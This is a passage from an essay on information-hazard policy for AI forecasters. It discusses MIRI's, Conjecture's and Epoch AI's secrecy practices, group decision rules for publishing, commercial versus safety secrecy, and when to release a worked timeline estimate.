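Independent critics are becoming harder to find. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, names several economists and philosophers who recently left universities for AI companies, and worries that the companies are hiring away the outside experts best able to criticise them. Reasons for moving include better pay and access to the technology. A critic who later joins a developer will still know whatever the forecaster told them in confidence, so it is worth asking critics about their career plans as well as their current employer.

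### MIRI's policy of withholding by default

In 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered research, not forecasts, but it addressed the same worry as secrecy about inside-view accounts. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called it the most extreme reaction yet to fears about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because other researchers would see its consequences.

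Nate Soares, who led MIRI, argued that nobody could tell in advance which of its insights would help capabilities. An insight might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. This makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster, so such an insight would be safe to share. Or it might be like probability theory, which can't sort photographs of cats by itself but was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. MIRI might need years to find out which of these its work resembled, so Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

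He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. A forecaster who intends to publish everything may likewise avoid asking how developers could combine two methods, even if the answer would greatly change the estimated date.

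Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get feedback from outsiders, and it would help other safety researchers less. He also conceded that the longer MIRI waited to release its work, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

Later accounts differ about how strict the policy was. By one account, people on a research programme could publish a result without any bureaucracy if they all thought it should obviously be public. The policy was meant to keep people from feeling pressure to decide too early. Taylor remembered a stricter rule against asking colleagues what they were working on. One commenter defended such rules, arguing that military and intelligence organisations routinely keep similar secrets. A critic replied that this rule hid only who had a secret project, which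 would tell a competitor almost nothing about AI. Staff could have said they were working on something secret without saying what it was.

A team that worked with Soares feared that his way of thinking would spread from safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. A researcher on the team later made a rough estimate of this risk. The researcher now saw a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, the researcher put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% with caution and 7.5% without. The researcher had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would make those risks about 7% and 22.5%.

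By the end, the researcher thought the team had had too little evidence for its fear and should have shared more. Soares objected to the description of his views. He said he had thought some of his ideas might speed up capabilities, but had not been confident that any particular idea would work. He also attributed the team's confidentiality to its own leader's judgement, not to himself.

Soares judged in December 2020 that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents acceleration, because a programme that mostly failed may not have produced anything worth stealing. Nor does the failure show that secrecy was a mistake, since the programme was a long shot and might have failed in public too. The data that Clark hoped for mainly concern the drawbacks of secrecy. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by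 MIRI (2025), a reader complained that donors couldn't judge an organisation that hid most of its work. The reader suggested that MIRI at least disclose how many hours its secret projects had taken, what kind of projects they were, and whether they were still running. An employee answered that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had adopted closed research for that reason, but it left out full lists of its work because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one.

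MIRI now concentrates on telling the public and policymakers about the danger. It changed course in 2023, after it lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and found the public more receptive than expected. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an estimate that "catch-up" algorithmic progress might be as fast as 60× per year. Forecasters use numbers like this to set dates. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where its staff comment on AI news daily. The governance team has also published a sample treaty for halting the development of the most advanced AI, and MIRI could hardly argue for a halt while refusing to say roughly how much time it thought was left.

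### Labels at Conjecture and reviews at Epoch AI

Conjecture's policy gives every project one of three labels. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with specified groups, and a public project with anyone. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the company's "infohazard coordinator" must normally agree. Any new technical idea that might conceivably advance capabilities is secret by default. Staff can tell colleagues that they have a secret project but nothing more about it, which is the alternative MIRI's critic preferred. If an outsider asks directly, staff should admit that they are withholding something and explain why.

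These labels would suit a timing estimate well, because its parts need different treatment. A forecaster could make the date public, share the trend calculations privately with other forecasters while checking them for errors, and keep a research lead secret among three named people. Without a list of names, nobody can say who knows the lead or tell those people when they no longer need to keep it secret.

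The policy was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, though this doesn't show how closely staff follow it. The company had hoped that similar rules elsewhere would let organisations share secrets with more confidence. It later said that many people had supported the policy in conversation, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

Epoch AI used a lighter method when it launched in 2022. Staff told each other what they intended to publish, and colleagues could object. One reader asked how Epoch AI chose what to analyse and how to present it, since excitement about larger models could do harm, and noted that *The Economist* had shown its work under the title "The blessings of scale". Asked separately how often colleagues had objected, a member of the organisation recalled three in-depth conversations about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive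 change. But on at least three other occasions, Epoch AI had dropped a project or edited information out of an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

Epoch AI therefore did most of its withholding before anyone raised a formal objection. Staff who expect a review may drop the worst ideas early, so the reviews may have had effects that the three conversations don't show. These are one person's recollections of the organisation's first months, and outsiders can't judge whether the deleted material was dangerous. The same person thought that people in AI safety had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more because they already had strong reasons to invest. Epoch AI now regularly publishes detailed measurements of AI progress, including its Capabilities Index and the lag between open and closed models.

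### Who should decide

The unilateralist's curse, which leaves the decision to the least worried person, affects even careful people. If 20 researchers have the same dangerous idea and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The usual remedy is to decide together. If three people decide by majority vote, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly favoring release, the chance of a wrong release is 0.7%. This works only if all 20 researchers know about each other and accept the vote.

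A rule that lets anyone block publication causes the opposite problem. Suppose a useful warning should be released, and each of the 20 has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. If they must all agree, there is a 64% chance that the warning stays secret. Conjecture's rule for publishing private information requires agreement from everyone on the project, and then from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. On a five-person project, the same error rate would block 23% of good publications before any outsider saw them. A majority vote is safer for a warning, but a veto makes more sense when a wrong release would do far more harm than a wrong refusal, as with a working method.

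Shared decisions can also suffer from groupthink. The 0.7% figure assumes that the three people make their mistakes independently, but they may have read the same essays, depend on the same funder or defer to the same senior colleague. If there is a 4% chance that they all accept the same bad argument for publishing, the risk of a wrong release is at least 4%, and adding people who think alike won't reduce it. They may also all accept a bad argument for secrecy. The team that worked with Soares may be an example, since its members relied on his view of a danger they found hard to assess themselves. Members should therefore write down their verdicts before discussing them, and at least one member should come from outside the group's usual circle.

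If an idea is simple enough that 20 people have probably had it, and none of them has published it, some may have thought it dangerous. Others may have thought it wrong or been too busy, so a researcher with the same idea has reason to consult someone before publishing, but not to give up on publishing. This applies mainly to research leads. Many people have already published bare dates for AGI, so one more careless forecast changes little.

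### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

AI companies have good commercial reasons to withhold the same information they would withhold for safety. In 2018 Axios reported that OpenAI, in its charter, expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. OpenAI later withheld o1's training method, but it would have had a reason to hide that from rivals even if the method were harmless.

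Conjecture's policy also shows this overlap. It covers only information that could speed up AGI development and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. But one of its examples of a hazard is letting outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in an already published technique for training AI faster, which any company would want to hide from its competitors. The coordinator who kept track of the secrets was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who also had commercial responsibilities.

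Two leaks at Anthropic in spring 2026 involved different mixtures of these motives. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #162* reports that in the same week the public learned of Mythos, an unreleased model that Anthropic thought was a step change in hacking ability, and obtained the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had a safety reason to keep Mythos itself away from attackers, while its reasons for protecting the source code were probably mostly commercial. The news about Mythos also gave rivals the kind of information a capability forecast would, because they learned that a more capable model already existed.

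Outsiders can ask several questions to work out why a company is keeping information secret. Would it still do so if no rival could profit from the information? Does it withhold evidence that makes it look careful as readily as evidence that makes it look careless? Has it said when the secrecy will end? The most useful question is whether it lets someone with no commercial stake read the material and disagree publicly, because a company that only wants to keep rivals from copying its methods can safely agree to this. Independent forecasters should answer similar questions, since keeping their reasoning secret also protects them from criticism.

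### Telling a government or an outside evaluator

Officials can act on an estimate without publishing it. Hashim describes reports that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and that the government would approve customers one by one in the meantime. Officials were worried about hacking but had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. A private forecast could lead to similar restrictions, and if it were wrong, neither the company nor the public could point out the mistake.

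An outside evaluator can check evidence that a forecaster can't, but only if the company provides enough access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal way around its safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI also had no obligation to follow the institute's advice. A forecaster who relies on an evaluator's verdict should therefore say what the evaluator saw and when.

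Governments' existing arrangements with AI companies don't suit forecasts well. Pre-release tests examine a finished model. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, the US government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one of its officials, Emil Michael, to set up ways of reporting incidents. Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, so a warning about a capability two years away would need a different process, with someone able to judge the reasoning behind it. Agreeing to receive reports also doesn't commit an agency to keeping them secret. Before sending an agency anything sensitive, a forecaster should ask in writing who will read it, whether public-records law could force its release, and whether the agency may pass it to companies or the armed forces.

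To decide how many evaluators to hire or when to have a law ready, most officials need a date, a range, and some reason to trust the estimate. They don't need a research lead unless their agency can test whether the lead works or warn the developers who are close to using it.

### One estimate from draft to release

The hypothetical little-known researcher from earlier expected an AI that could run its own research programme to arrive in 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2045, and safety methods to arrive in 2034. In the draft, the researcher also named a promising combination of a memory method and a training method, and repeated what a friend had said in confidence about an unreleased model.

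The researcher shows the combination to two critics, an engineer who trains large models and a forecaster with no ties to an AI company. They write their verdicts separately, and both give it a 20% chance of working. The researcher guesses that publishing it has a 5% chance of leading a developer to try it, and that someone would otherwise find it in three years. The expected acceleration is 0.2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.03 years, or 11 days. This is small, but governments and safety planners would gain even less from the names of the two methods, so the researcher leaves them out.

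The friend's report is harder to remove because it has already influenced the date. Without it, the researcher's median is 2032. The researcher publishes that year and says it excludes confidential information. Publishing 2031 might let the friend's employer, or its rivals, work out what the researcher had heard. Planners lose little from the omission, since a second-hand story is weak evidence. If the friend thinks the model is dangerous, an evaluator with access to the company could find out much more than readers of the forecast.

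The public trend alone points to 2035, so a competitor can infer that hidden technical reasoning made the researcher's date three years earlier. The researcher accepts this because few developers will change their plans on an unknown person's word. The researcher states in the published estimate that about a third of the reasoning is technical and private, that two critics have read it, and that one of them would have chosen 2034. The chief scientist of a leading AI company should be more careful. That person could publish the 2035 date, labeled as a trend forecast rather than a personal prediction, and give the earlier date and the reasons for it to an outside evaluator.

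The researcher keeps the statement that AI systems can't continue learning after training, since Hassabis has said publicly that AGI needs this ability, but deletes the claim that this gap matters more than any other. The researcher also keeps both safety problems. Developers already know that their models lose track of instructions during long tasks, and the draft doesn't propose a solution. The researcher also explains why safety methods might take until 2034, because this explanation is the part most useful to safety researchers and least likely to appear elsewhere.

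The date should be published immediately. It is October 2026, and the researcher thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that the capability will arrive by 2028. If it does, and a government needs a year to prepare, a warning after early 2027 would be too late. Someone working from the 2032 median would think the warning could wait until 2031, by which point the capability might well exist. The length of any delay should therefore depend on the early end of the distribution.

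### When secrecy is failing

Signs of a leak often appear before anyone admits to it. Strangers may ask about the exact detail the forecaster withheld, or a rumour may repeat the date with a garbled version of the reasons. Another warning sign is that nobody can say who knows the secret. Conjecture's policy tries to prevent this with its lists and by having staff discuss sensitive projects aloud instead of in writing. The company designed the policy to stop accidental leaks, not spies, but spying is also a real danger. In October 2026 Hashim and Irwin reported that the FBI had arrested someone accused of spying on OpenAI.

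Secrecy can also fail without a leak. People may notice what is missing, as Flyorov did when papers on fission disappeared from the journals. Another research group may publish the same lead. Even a secret that is still safe may no longer be worth keeping, for instance if the critics have stopped reading new drafts, or if people now answer every awkward question with "too dangerous to discuss".

A forecaster who discovers a leak shouldn't automatically try to suppress it. Conjecture advises against trying to make public information private again, partly because this draws attention to it. If rivals already know about a research lead, hiding it mainly harms safety researchers, who could otherwise be looking for ways to make the resulting system safe. But if only one or two trusted people have learned the information by accident, it may be enough to add them to the list of people allowed to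 know and explain the rules to them.

The researcher should decide in advance when to reconsider any secrecy, because it is easy to continue it out of habit. The table gives a schedule for the invented estimate.

| Date or event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Every three months, as in Conjecture's reviews | Whether each withheld part is still sensitive and who knows it |
| Someone else publishes the combination of methods | Release the full reasoning, including any doubts about whether it works |
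| A public model works alone for nine days | Revise the date, since the friend's report no longer has to stay out of it |
| The researcher's median moves by more than a year | Publish the new date promptly, because planners are using the old one |
| Safety researchers develop a defence | Release the details that the defence makes harmless |
| A government creates a confidential process for forecasts | Offer it the evidence that only officials can check |
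| The researcher accepts a job at an AI company | Publish whatever is safe before signing a confidentiality agreement |
| March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | Compare the result with the forecast and explain any error |

The job offer is the most urgent of these because it may leave only a few weeks to act. Kokotajlo did not publish his promised sequel while he worked at OpenAI. A forecaster in his position could give the critics the unpublished reasoning before starting the job, with written permission to release it if one of the other events occurs.
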